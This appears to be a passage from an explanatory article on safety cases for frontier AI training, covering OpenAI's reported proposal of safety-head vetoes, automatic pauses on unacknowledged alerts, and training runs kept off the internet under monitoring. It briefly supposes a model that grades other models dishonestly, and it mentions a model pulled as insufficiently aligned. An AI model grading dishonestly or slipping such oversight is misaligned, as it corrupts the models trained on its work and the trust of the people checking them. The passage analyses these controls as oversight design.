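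With automatic updates, a case can be current in every detail without anyone having thought about whether its argument still makes sense. The company that wants to proceed also writes the case, so it will tend to look for supporting evidence. Reviewers should therefore ask what evidence would prove the main claim wrong and whether anyone has looked for it.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

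On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed applying this approach to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match, because each new level of capability brings new complexities.

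*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, describes the main rules OpenAI has proposed for training frontier AI. Several senior managers, such as a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to incidents, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically.

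The veto would give the head of safety more power over training than OpenAI's safety advisers have over releases, because OpenAI's published framework lets the chief executive reject their advice. But it is still a veto within one company, and the people who hold it may all be under pressure to meet the same deadline. The performance reviews would give managers a personal reason to prevent incidents, but perhaps also a reason to classify a borderline event as less serious.

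Another rule would reopen old decisions when a model used to train others is found to be misaligned. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace everything such a model was used for, such as producing training data or grading another model's answers. If engineers discovered that a model had graded dishonestly, they could then find the later models that learned from its grades. The safety cases for those later models would need a new review, even if their own safeguards had not changed.

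The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the proposal would be enough, but he writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it.

Reviewers cannot simply reuse the safety case for training when they decide whether employees, and later the public, can use a model. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training. Once employees or customers use a model for practical work, it needs wider access, and a claim that it is safe because it cannot reach the internet no longer holds once it is connected. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the product at that stage.
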